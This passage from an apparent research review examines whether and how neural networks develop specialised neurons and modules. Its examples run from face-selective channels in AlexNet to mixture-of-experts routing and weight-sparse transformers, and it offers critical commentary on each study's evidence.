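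ImageNet has no category for faces, and the categories most harmed by ablating the face-selective neurons included several breeds of dog, as well as "seat belt" and "cradle", whose photographs often contain people. "Face module" would therefore be a misleading name for this group. Ablating the word-selective neurons mainly harmed the recognition of insects and of objects such as padlocks and wallets. The neurons probably respond to visual features that are common in faces or words but also occur elsewhere.

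Specialised neurons can therefore develop without labels. Barlow Twins pushes the parts of the output to be independent, which might favour specialisation, but neurons selective for the same four kinds of picture also appeared with another label-free method and with ordinary training on ImageNet labels. All three methods require a network to distinguish many kinds of image. This also fits the results of Gupta and Dobs, since training that lets a network give every object the same label does little to make it represent the differences between objects.

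Prince and colleagues trained another AlexNet on a narrower task, recognising 3,372 people. It became good at telling faces apart, but it predicted activity in one of the brain's main face regions less well (a correlation of 0.32) than the face-selective neurons of the label-free network did (0.58).

### Networks that never saw a face

ImageNet contains many faces, although it has no "face" category. To test whether a network needs to see faces to develop channels that respond selectively to them, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every image with a human or other primate face, including cartoons, using face-detection software and then two human judges. This left 662,619 of about 1.28 million training images, in 736 of the 1,000 categories. They trained AlexNet on these images and looked for face-selective channels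 in its last convolutional layer.

| | Ordinary AlexNet | AlexNet trained without faces |
|---|---|---|
| Face-selective channels | 4 | 2 |
| Average response to faces divided by response to the next-best category | 3.63 | 1.29 |
| Average breadth of response (1 = equal for all categories) | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy at recognising that an image shows a face | 93.9% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy at telling 133 people apart | 65.9% | 69.3% |

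The breadth score for a channel is

S = (average response)² / (average squared response)

where both averages run over 205 categories. A channel that responded to only one category would score 1/205, or about 0.005.

Xu and colleagues conclude that a face module can emerge without any experience of faces, but their results support a weaker claim. They counted a channel as face-selective if its response to faces was stronger than its response to any of the other 204 categories, by a statistically significant margin. If each of the layer's 256 channels were equally likely to respond most to any category, 256/205 ≈ 1.25 channels would respond most to faces by chance, before the significance test is applied. The network trained without faces had two face-selective channels, and five more networks trained the same way had one or two each. These counts are close to what one might find for an arbitrary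 category. The researchers measured the channels' responses but did not ablate the channels, so there is no evidence that they do a separate job.

The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. To test recognition, the researchers added new dense layers on top of the convolutional ones and trained them on photographs of faces. The first new layer alone had about 177 million weights. As Hewitt and Liang showed with control tasks, such a large probe can learn much of a task by itself. Comparing the results with the same test on an untrained network would show how much the deprived network's own features contribute.

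The effects of deprivation are clearer. Upright faces activated the ordinary network's most selective channels more strongly than upside-down faces did, as happens in the human brain. In the deprived network, orientation made no significant difference, and its representations of faces were more like those of an unfamiliar object, bowling pins. Seeing faces therefore seems to sharpen selectivity for them. However, the deprived network was also trained on about half as many images and fewer categories. Removing the same number of images at random would be a good control for this.

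### Selective neurons in untrained networks

Some selectivity doesn't require training. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, found face-selective neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with randomly permuted weights by comparing its responses to faces and to 15 other classes. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* cites findings that neurons preferring a certain number of items appear both in a network trained on ImageNet and in random networks. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* also mentions earlier work in which random networks classified images and reconstructed damaged ones.

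A neuron with random weights responds to an arbitrary pattern of light and dark areas. Photographs of faces share a similar layout of light and dark, so among thousands of such neurons a few will happen to respond more to faces than to anything else.

Prince and colleagues compared this selectivity with that of trained networks. In the first dense layer, 14.6% of the neurons in an untrained AlexNet were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 35.7% after training. The selectivity of the untrained neurons was about half as strong by the study's statistical measure. It also did not carry over to a second set of pictures, which were in colour instead of grey and showed a wider range of objects. The untrained neurons were probably responding to properties of the particular pictures. Studies that report selective neurons therefore need to test them on new images.

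### Twenty tasks in one recurrent network

Image networks receive very different pictures for different functions, which could make the functions easy to separate. Other experiments keep the inputs similar across tasks and add an input that indicates which task to perform. In one such experiment, researchers trained recurrent networks of 256 neurons on 20 tasks adapted from animal experiments. The tasks included responding in the direction of a stimulus, responding in the opposite direction, choosing the stronger of two stimuli, and remembering a stimulus during a delay.

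To find out which neurons served which tasks, they calculated each neuron's task variance, which is how much its activity varies between the different stimuli in a task. Suppose a neuron has activity 0, 1 and 2 for three directions in task A, and activity 1 for all three in task B. Its average activity is the same in both tasks, but its variance is 2/3 in A and zero in B, so it carries information about the stimulus only in A. For any pair of tasks, the researchers also calculated

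(variance in A − variance in B) / (variance in A + variance in B)

which is 1 for this neuron and would be 0 for one that varied equally in both.

They then used k-means to sort the neurons by their variances across all 20 tasks, and found about 15 groups. These groups are based on activations, not weights, and neurons in the same group could have quite different connections. Ablating the groups one at a time showed that they had different functions. One mattered mainly for tasks that required a response in the opposite direction. Two others served decisions about the two types of stimulus. Another was active both in decisions and in tasks that required remembering a quantity. Most groups therefore corresponded to steps that several tasks share rather than to single tasks.

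To see what this depended on, the researchers trained 256 networks with every combination of four activation functions, two architectures, two kinds of starting weights, four penalties on weights and four penalties on activity. The activation function had by far the greatest influence on the number of groups:

| Activation function | Can be negative? | Has an upper limit? | Typical number of groups |
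|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU or softplus | No | No | More than five, in over 80% of networks |
| Rectified tanh | No | Yes | Two, in about 80% of networks |
| Tanh | Yes | Yes | Two, in about 80% of networks |

Two groups was the smallest number the algorithm could return, so that result may well mean there are no real groups. The comparison covers only networks that learned all 20 tasks, so data and tasks alone can't explain the difference. Saha and colleagues found a similar difference between tanh and softplus networks on their 11 tasks.

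It is less clear which property of the activation function matters. The table suggests that the lack of an upper limit is decisive, because rectified tanh also can't be negative, yet it rarely produced groups. But no ordinary recurrent network with tanh or rectified tanh learned all the tasks, so the figures for these two functions come only from networks with gates, which are more complicated. Other studies suggest that the sign matters instead. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, report groups of specialised neurons when activations had to be positive. In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, ReLU and sigmoid networks developed similar patterns of activity, while tanh networks developed different ones. Sigmoid has an upper limit, as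 tanh does, but is always positive.

If the sign of activations matters, that would fit the range condition of Dorrell and colleagues, which applies when activations can't be negative. But their theory also relies on a penalty on activity, and in the 256 networks such penalties had much less effect than the activation function.

### Shared computations without specialised neurons

Driscoll and colleagues used a similar set-up with 15 tasks to study what the tasks share. They looked for fixed points, patterns of activity that would persist indefinitely if the network's input stayed the same. A network that has to store a direction can use a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. The stimulus moves the activity to the matching point on the ring, where it stays after the stimulus disappears.

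If two tasks both require this kind of memory, the network could use one ring or two. To find out, the researchers blended the inputs for the two tasks:

input = (1 − α) × (input for task A) + α × (input for task B)

Researchers compared two memory tasks in one network, one with a response towards the stimulus and one with a response away from it. They shifted the network's task input from one task to the other by increasing α from 0 to 1 in small steps, and located the fixed points at each step. The ring of fixed points changed smoothly all the way, so both tasks use the same ring. Earlier in the trial, while the stimulus was present, the network kept the tasks apart by moving towards a different fixed point in each.

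Sharing also occurred in networks nearly ten times as large and without noise, so a shortage of neurons doesn't explain it. But in the double addition experiment of Csordás and colleagues, networks learned the same operation twice, perhaps because each addition had its own inputs and outputs. The memory tasks shared their inputs and outputs and differed only in the instruction.

Driscoll and colleagues found such shared computations in every kind of network they examined, but found that the computations had their own groups of neurons only when activations had to be positive. The tasks may therefore determine which computations a network needs and can reuse, while the activation function influences whether each computation has its own neurons. This fits Saha and colleagues' tanh networks, whose functions were easier to separate by mixtures of neurons than by individual neurons.

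### What survives random labels

Random labels break the connection between an image's content and its label. Filan and colleagues still found clusters in networks that had memorised random labels. Cichy and colleagues, however, found no brain-like order of layers in a network trained with them.

Together, these results suggest that learning anything, however arbitrary, may be enough to produce clusters in the weights, while a brain-like order of layers seems to require images and answers that are meaningfully related. The network that Prince and colleagues trained suggests that this relation need not come from labels. Its selectivity for faces, scenes and words rose with depth, presumably because similar photographs tend to show similar things. Random labels are worse than no labels in this respect because they force a network to separate images that look alike.

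The two random-label experiments used different networks and measured different kinds of order, so the comparison is only tentative. One could settle the question by training a single convolutional network to memorise random labels for real photographs, then measuring both its clusters and its levels of representation.

### Goals that change in parts

The experiments described so far gave different networks different tasks. Kashtan and Alon instead changed the goal while networks were evolving in a computer simulation. The networks became modular when successive goals combined the same sub-problems in different ways, which is called modularly varying goals.

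A small example shows why this might happen. Suppose one part of a network outputs 1 if there is a pattern on the left of an image, and another part does the same for the right. A final neuron adds the two outputs and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold. It detects "left and right" if the threshold is 1.5, and "left or right" if it is 0.5. Switching between these goals therefore requires changing only one number, whereas a network that mixes information from both sides throughout might need twenty changed.

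That difference is decisive in evolution, because mutations are random and each one alters little. If a network has 100 weights and a mutation changes one of them, a single necessary change will turn up fairly soon, but twenty specific changes could take so long that competitors needing fewer changes take over. Gradient descent adjusts every weight at each step, in a direction that lowers the loss, so making twenty changes may be hardly more difficult than making one. It also trains a single network rather than selecting among competitors. Networks that learn several tasks are normally trained on all of them mixed together, so they must be able to do them all at once and gain nothing from being quick to change.

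Kashtan and Alon's result is therefore evidence about selection. It doesn't show that changing goals would have the same effect on networks trained by gradient descent, and the recurrent networks with 20 tasks give some reason to doubt that it would. When those networks learned tasks one after another, with a method that protects earlier learning, their neurons developed mixed selectivity for different tasks. The protective method may have contributed to this, and the tasks did not alternate as they do in the evolutionary experiments.

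### Different properties, different causes

Even within one kind of network, the relative influence of architecture and training can differ between properties. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* compares deep networks with biological vision on 13 properties. The comparison includes an untrained VGG-16 and five architectures trained to classify objects: VGG-16, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and two sizes of ResNet.

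| Where the property appears | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network and all trained ones | 2 | Sensitivity to relative size |
| All trained networks only | 4 | Confusion of mirror images, Weber's law |
| Untrained network only | 1 | Global advantage |
| One trained network only | 1 | Thatcher effect |
| None | 5 | Effects of occlusion, processing of 3D shape |

Weber's law means that the smallest noticeable change in a quantity is proportional to the quantity itself. It was absent from the untrained network but present in all five trained ones, so it probably comes from training. The untrained VGG-16 showed a global advantage, the tendency for overall shape to count more than detail, but the trained one did not. The Thatcher effect is people's difficulty in noticing that a face's eyes and mouth have been flipped when the whole face is upside down. Only GoogLeNet showed it,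 so among networks trained to classify objects it may depend on the architecture.

No single factor could produce all these patterns. However, the comparison includes only one untrained architecture, and all the trained networks learned to classify objects. Five properties never appeared, and the comparison can't show whether the architectures or the task were unsuitable. Two of the five are depth ordering and the division of objects into parts, and neither may be of much use for just naming the object in a photograph.

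## Experiments that change size, sparsity or training time

If the compute regime produces the order in a network's weights, then changing the network's size, its connections or the length of its training should change that order even when the data stay the same. Béna and Goodman ran the most controlled test of this, using a recurrent network with two halves, each densely connected internally, and an adjustable number of connections between them.

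### Two halves with limited connections

Each half receives one handwritten digit. If the digits are both even or both odd, the correct answer is one of them, and otherwise it is the other.

The researchers measured how closely each half was linked to each digit in three ways. They trained a probe to read a digit from one half's activations. They trained a classifier on both halves together, then silenced one half and recorded how much worse the classifier became. They also kept one digit the same while changing the other, and measured how similar the half's activations remained. For each measure, they rescaled the result M so that 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one:

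M̄ = (M − b)/(1 − b)

where b is the baseline, for instance 0.1 for guessing among ten digits. A half's score is its M̄ for the first digit minus its M̄ for the second, and the network's specialisation is half the distance between the scores of its two halves. Suppose a probe on either half reads that half's own digit with 95% accuracy and the other digit with 60%. The rescaled values are 0.94 and 0.56, so one half scores 0.39, the other −0.39, and the network 0.39. If both halves held perfect information about both digits, the network would score 0, however well it did the task.

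On two of their measures, Béna and Goodman reported in 2021 a threshold for specialisation of less than 1% of the possible connections between a network's two halves. With 100 neurons per half, 1% is still 100 connections in each direction. Identifying a digit takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so that many connections could easily carry the identity of each half's digit to the other.

The structural separation score, Q, hides this because it depends on the proportion of connections between the halves, not their number. A network with two halves of 10,000 neurons each and a Q of 0.49 would have about a million connections in each direction between them. The thresholds from the small network therefore can't be applied to large ones. The relevant quantity is probably how much the connections can transmit compared with what the task requires.

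Forcing each half's output through five neurons increased specialisation, perhaps because the output stage could then do less of the computation itself. Specialisation was weaker when each half had its own output stage and the more confident half gave the answer. In that setup, one half often made most of the decisions, so it had to know both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that one half deciding while the other supplies information is also a division of labour, although their measures do not detect it.

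The data also affected specialisation, which became stronger when the researchers replaced the digits with letters and gave each half letters from a different set. What one half learned was then presumably less useful for recognising the other's input.

Specialisation also changed while the network was processing a single input. When there were many connections, specialisation dropped as soon as the halves began to communicate. It kept falling if the images were noisy, because each moment brought new information. When only one digit was visible, both halves specialised in that digit. A test at a single moment can therefore give an incomplete picture of what a part does.

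Béna and Goodman found that spare capacity made the halves of their network less specialised, which seems to conflict with Csordás and colleagues' finding that networks with spare capacity used more separate weights for different tasks. The findings can both be true, because a large half has room for separate sets of weights for recognising the first and second digits. The half as a whole then serves both digits, even if very few of its individual weights are used for both.

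These results come from a toy network, and Béna and Goodman acknowledge that such a simple set-up might prevent some specialisation. Whether a network is short of resources also depends on its task, so a model with billions of weights may be just as constrained if it has to predict every kind of text.

### When specialised groups appear during training

Some language models are built with their neurons already divided into groups. In a mixture-of-experts model, some or all layers contain many small feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of one large one. A learned router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring ones run. The model can therefore have a very large number of weights but use only a fraction of them for each token.

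Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, studied one such model, Switch Transformer, and a dense model of similar design, T5. They divided the neurons in each layer of the trained T5 into 16 groups, based on correlations between neurons. This labelled the neurons without altering the model.

They then tested 576 yes-or-no distinctions. Most were between two senses of a word, 39 were between true and false statements of fact, and eight came from standard language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For each distinction, they selected the 1% of neurons in a layer whose activations best separated the two kinds of text. A group counted as functional if it contained significantly more of these neurons than chance would predict. The share of functional groups was:

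| Model | Weights | Groups | Word senses | Facts | Language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Random | Random | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| T5 | Trained | Random | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| T5 | Trained | Correlated neurons | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| Switch Transformer | Random | Random | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Switch Transformer | Trained | Random | 22.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Switch Transformer | Trained | Its own experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |

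About a quarter of the random groups in the trained models passed the test for word senses. The test counts each distinction as independent, but a neuron that is good at one is often good at others. The fair comparison is therefore between random and real groups in the trained models. The difference is small for word senses and large for language tasks.

Specialised neurons were moderately concentrated. Functional experts in Switch Transformer contained about 1.5 to 1.6 times as many of them as an even spread would give, and functional groups in T5 contained 2.0 to 3.3 times as many. The grouping itself may explain some of this. T5's groups consist of correlated neurons, and neurons in the same Switch Transformer expert process the same tokens, so either grouping might gather similar neurons even in a network with random weights. The main results do not include a comparison with such a network.

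Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the groups matter by adding noise to about 3% of T5's groups, chosen for their role in language tasks. Average accuracy on those tasks fell by nearly 30%, to about the level of guessing. Performance also fell on tasks they had not used to choose the groups. These results show that the groups are important, but showing that they serve one function would also require evidence that other abilities survive.

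The evidence from Switch Transformer is weaker. The researchers restricted the model either to experts that were functional for a task or to the same number of other experts, then trained it further on that task. Average performance was 74.5 with the functional experts and 72.8 with the others, compared with 73.2 for the unrestricted model. The other experts may have learned to do the missing work during the further training.

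To study when the groups form, Zhang and colleagues trained both models from scratch and saved them at regular intervals. At each interval, they ranked the groups and the neurons separately by how well they made each distinction, and correlated each ranking with the next one. The correlation for groups reached 0.9 after about 15% of training, whereas the correlation for individual neurons did not stabilise until about 75%. They conclude that training first establishes a coarse division and then refines what each neuron does.

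An average over many neurons is steadier than the value for a single neuron, but this does not explain the whole difference, because random groups took longer to settle than the real ones. A more serious problem is that a high correlation between neighbouring points shows only that change has become slow. Many small changes in the same direction could still produce a very different final ranking. Comparing early rankings with the final one would better test whether the division is already in place.

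### Overlap before training begins

Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, examined a much earlier period. They trained a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters from scratch and, at every step, applied attribution patching, the method used by Han and colleagues. They used 14 tasks covering language, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and listed the top 1% of neurons (983) for each task.

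Li and Li's main results concern three grammar tasks in which a noun has to agree with an earlier word, as in "this cat" and "these cats". One uses regular nouns, one uses irregular nouns such as "mice", and one puts an adjective before the noun. Before the first training step, when all the weights were still random, the lists for regular and irregular nouns shared 15.3% of their neurons. Two random lists would share about 1%. The 15.3% overlap is also about 3.6 times Li and Li's stricter baseline of 4.2%, the average overlap of these two tasks with the adjective task at the first step. This ratio is for one of 91 possible pairs of tasks.

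An untrained network has learned no grammar, so the overlap must come from the inputs and the architecture. In both tasks, the last word before the answer changes in the same way, for instance from "this" to "these", so the same neurons respond to the change even if their weights are random.

In the adjective task, both versions end in the same adjective, and every first-layer neuron scored exactly zero. This is probably because Pythia's feed-forward parts run alongside attention instead of after it, so a first-layer neuron can respond only to the word at its own position. Li and Li leave the cause open because inserting a random word before the noun did not have the same effect as an adjective. The explanation would still hold if the random words differed between the two versions, since the last word would then have changed.

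Part of the overlap that Han and colleagues found between language tasks could arise in the same way, because several of their tasks also change the last word before the answer.

Training then greatly increased the overlap between the two tasks. The overlap stayed at 13–16% for 17 steps, jumped by 6.7 percentage points at the next step, and by another 15.4 points at step 80. By step 85 it was 54%, about three and a half times the initial value. A second run also showed two jumps, at steps 23–25 and 74–75. Li and Li argue that avoiding interference can't be why networks separated functions, because the pattern existed before learning. Their argument holds for the initial overlap, but interference could still have contributed to the much larger overlap that developed later.

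Overlap rose and stayed higher only in language, the domain the model was learning. The model's loss fell on the language tasks but hardly changed on physical and social reasoning. The physical tasks shared about as many neurons with other domains as with each other, apart from a brief rise for two of them. This fits the weak separation in GPT-2, which could do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones.

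The neurons that the regular and irregular tasks shared received 2.25 to 2.73 times as much gradient as those for the adjective task, but the two groups had weights and weight updates of about the same size. This is probably because the training algorithm divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so larger gradients do not necessarily produce larger updates. Neurons can therefore begin to specialise without their weights growing. The specialisation might still affect which of a neuron's weights are large, but total weight size does not measure that.

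These results need caution because *Pre-carved Niches* is a small preprint based on two runs of one model, which differed in numerical precision and possibly in other settings. Most of the analysis covers the first 85 steps, when the learning rate was still rising, so it describes how specialisation starts, not what it looks like in a finished model. Li and Li also suggest that physical reasoning becomes separate only in larger models, somewhere between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. They describe this as relayed evidence from published versions of Pythia and had not measured anything at 2.8 billion themselves.

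A proper test of how size affects specialisation would apply the same measure to ordinary dense models of several sizes, all trained on the same data. Neither Han and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues nor Li and Li ran such a test. The Pythia models would be suitable because they come in many sizes and share their training data.

### Experts for words and experts for subjects

Sparsity is easier to study because researchers can impose it. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, different tokens use different weights, though the experts may not specialise in ways people would find natural.

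In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained two mixture-of-experts models with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. Each model had 14 billion parameters and 128 experts, and used about 1 billion parameters and 8 experts per token. They then clustered tokens by the experts the router sent them to. In the standard model, the clusters corresponded to surface categories such as prepositions, definite articles and proper names, so the words of a single document were scattered across many clusters.

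The other model, EMO, had one additional rule:

1. Average the router's scores over all the tokens in a document.
2. Put the experts with the highest averages in a pool for that document.
3. Let each token use only experts from the pool.

The researchers varied the size of the pool randomly between documents so that the model would learn to work with any number of experts. They also had to change how they calculated a standard part of the training loss that encourages equal use of all experts. When they calculated it over only a few documents, it pushed each document's tokens towards many different experts, which conflicted with keeping them within the document's pool. Calculating it over many more documents solved the problem.

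EMO's clusters corresponded to subjects, such as health, American politics, and reviews of films and books. The rule forces tokens within a document to share experts, but it doesn't require two medical documents to use the same ones, and the model received no subject labels. The model therefore learned to group documents by subject, although the rule strongly encouraged this. In both models, expert use differed more between subjects in later layers than in early ones, which is a further sign of organisation by depth.

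Wang and colleagues kept only the most relevant experts for each subject. On general knowledge tests, EMO lost about 1 percentage point with 25% of its experts and about 3 points with 12.5%, while the standard model lost about 10 and 15 points. The standard model's experts do have functions, but a mathematics question also contains prepositions and punctuation, so it needs experts of many kinds. Whether a network appears modular can therefore depend on whether researchers look for the divisions it uses.

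With the rule, the complete EMO model scored slightly lower than the standard one on four of five sets of tests (for example, 12.0% against 13.9% on school mathematics) and slightly higher on the fifth.

### Transformers with very few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the individual weights sparse, whereas a mixture-of-experts model still has dense weights inside each expert. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had very few connections. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point.

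They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task with every neuron and channel outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. At the same loss on ordinary code, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in the dense models. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

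Some circuits were simple enough to understand completely. The circuit for quotation marks relies on two neurons in the first layer. One detects any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The main parts of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine of them.

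Another circuit detects whether one list is nested inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If this account is correct, the model should misclassify long nested lists as simple ones, because the average falls as a list gets longer. For example, a nested list with two opening brackets among 40 tokens averages 0.05, while a simple list with one bracket among ten tokens averages 0.1. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete model failed on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This suggests that the dense models used a similar method, even though their circuits are harder to isolate.

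Small circuits aren't necessarily separate, because they can share parts. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts, especially in more complex tasks, were still spread over several neurons or channels that also did other work, though much less than in dense models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the analysis to single weights and reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, which is not true of dense models.

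With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening a model while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. All the models learned from Python code, so this comes close to a test of size with the data held fixed. But widening also left each neuron with fewer connections, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of size and sparsity, and the result may not apply to dense models.

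Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. They also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits understandable.

### Competition between groups of neurons

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, left the weights unrestricted and made groups of neurons compete. They divided a layer of a small image network into four groups. For each image, only the group with the strongest activations stayed on, and the others were set to zero. They converted the strengths of the groups into probabilities, q, and added this term to the loss:

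routing loss = (average of H(q) over the images) − H(average of q over the images)

where H is entropy, here between 0 (one clear favourite) and 1.39 (an even split). The first part is low when each image clearly favours one group, and the second keeps all the groups in use. If every image clearly favours one group and all groups are equally popular, the routing loss is 0 − 1.39 = −1.39, its minimum. If every image favours the same group, or no image favours any, it is 0. The term contains no information about the classes of the images.

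On a set of photographs in 100 classes, the most active group in the second dense layer gave 0.649 units of information about the class, out of a possible 1.39. The figure was 0.036 for an ordinary network divided into blocks and 0.049 for one trained with the clusterability loss of Golechha and colleagues. Accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for the ordinary network. Similar classes, such as different dogs, fell in the same group about three times as often as expected by chance.

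The ablation results are less clear. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group that was most often the most active for it. They then ablated one group at a time and compared the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, on the group's own classes and on all others:

| Network | Second layer, own classes | Second layer, other classes | Third layer, own classes | Third layer, other classes |
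|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2 | 21.6 | 19.9 | 13.1 |
| Clusterability loss | 37.4 | 15.5 | 24.5 | 10.6 |
| Sparse competition | 22.4 | 11.4 | 27.3 | 9.2 |

In the second layer, ablating a group affected its own classes more than other classes by 11.0 points with competition and 10.6 without it, even though the groups in the ordinary network were arbitrary blocks of neurons. Some difference is expected even without specialisation, because ablating the block that responds most strongly to a class removes more of the signal for that class than for others. The third layer provides better evidence of specialisation, where the difference was 18.2 points with competition and 6.8 without it. The clusterability loss also produced large differences, but one or two of the four groups then held most of the classes.

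Information about the class also rose with depth when the researchers applied competition to one layer at a time, from 0.41 in the first dense layer to 0.50 in the second and 0.66 in the third. These figures come from single runs, but they fit the view that later layers represent more abstract categories.

### What ordinary training leaves undone

Even if networks already group their functions, researchers need special methods to get more than specialisation. EMO's experts have to work after most of the others are removed, and a circuit in a weight-sparse model has to be small enough for a person to follow. An ordinary loss function rewards neither property, so a part can specialise and still depend on the rest of the network.

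Rossigneux and Haroun showed that groups can specialise without becoming able to work alone. They kept their routing loss but left all the groups switched on during training. The most active group still gave information about the class, but the network performed much worse when only that group stayed on during testing. The same is plausibly true of the large language models that Han and colleagues studied, in which the most important neurons for a domain were fairly distinct but the weaker contributors overlapped much more.

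The effects of these methods on performance and efficiency help to show why ordinary training does not produce separate parts. EMO and sparse competition reduced performance only slightly, so networks with clearer divisions can do nearly as well as ordinary ones, but nothing in gradient descent particularly favours them. Filan and colleagues similarly made networks far more clustered, with no loss of accuracy, by changing their starting weights. Weight-sparse networks are much less efficient, which suggests that having many connections per neuron is valuable, probably because functions can then share neurons. Some of that inefficiency is technical, however, since current hardware handles scattered weights poorly and many neurons in the sparse models stopped working during training.

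The timing of pressure to separate functions may also matter. Wang and colleagues applied EMO's pool rule to a standard model only in a final phase of training. The model showed signs of division by subject, but it did not do as well as a model trained with the rule from the start. This may be because groups form early, as Zhang and colleagues propose, but the model also had less time to reorganise under the rule.
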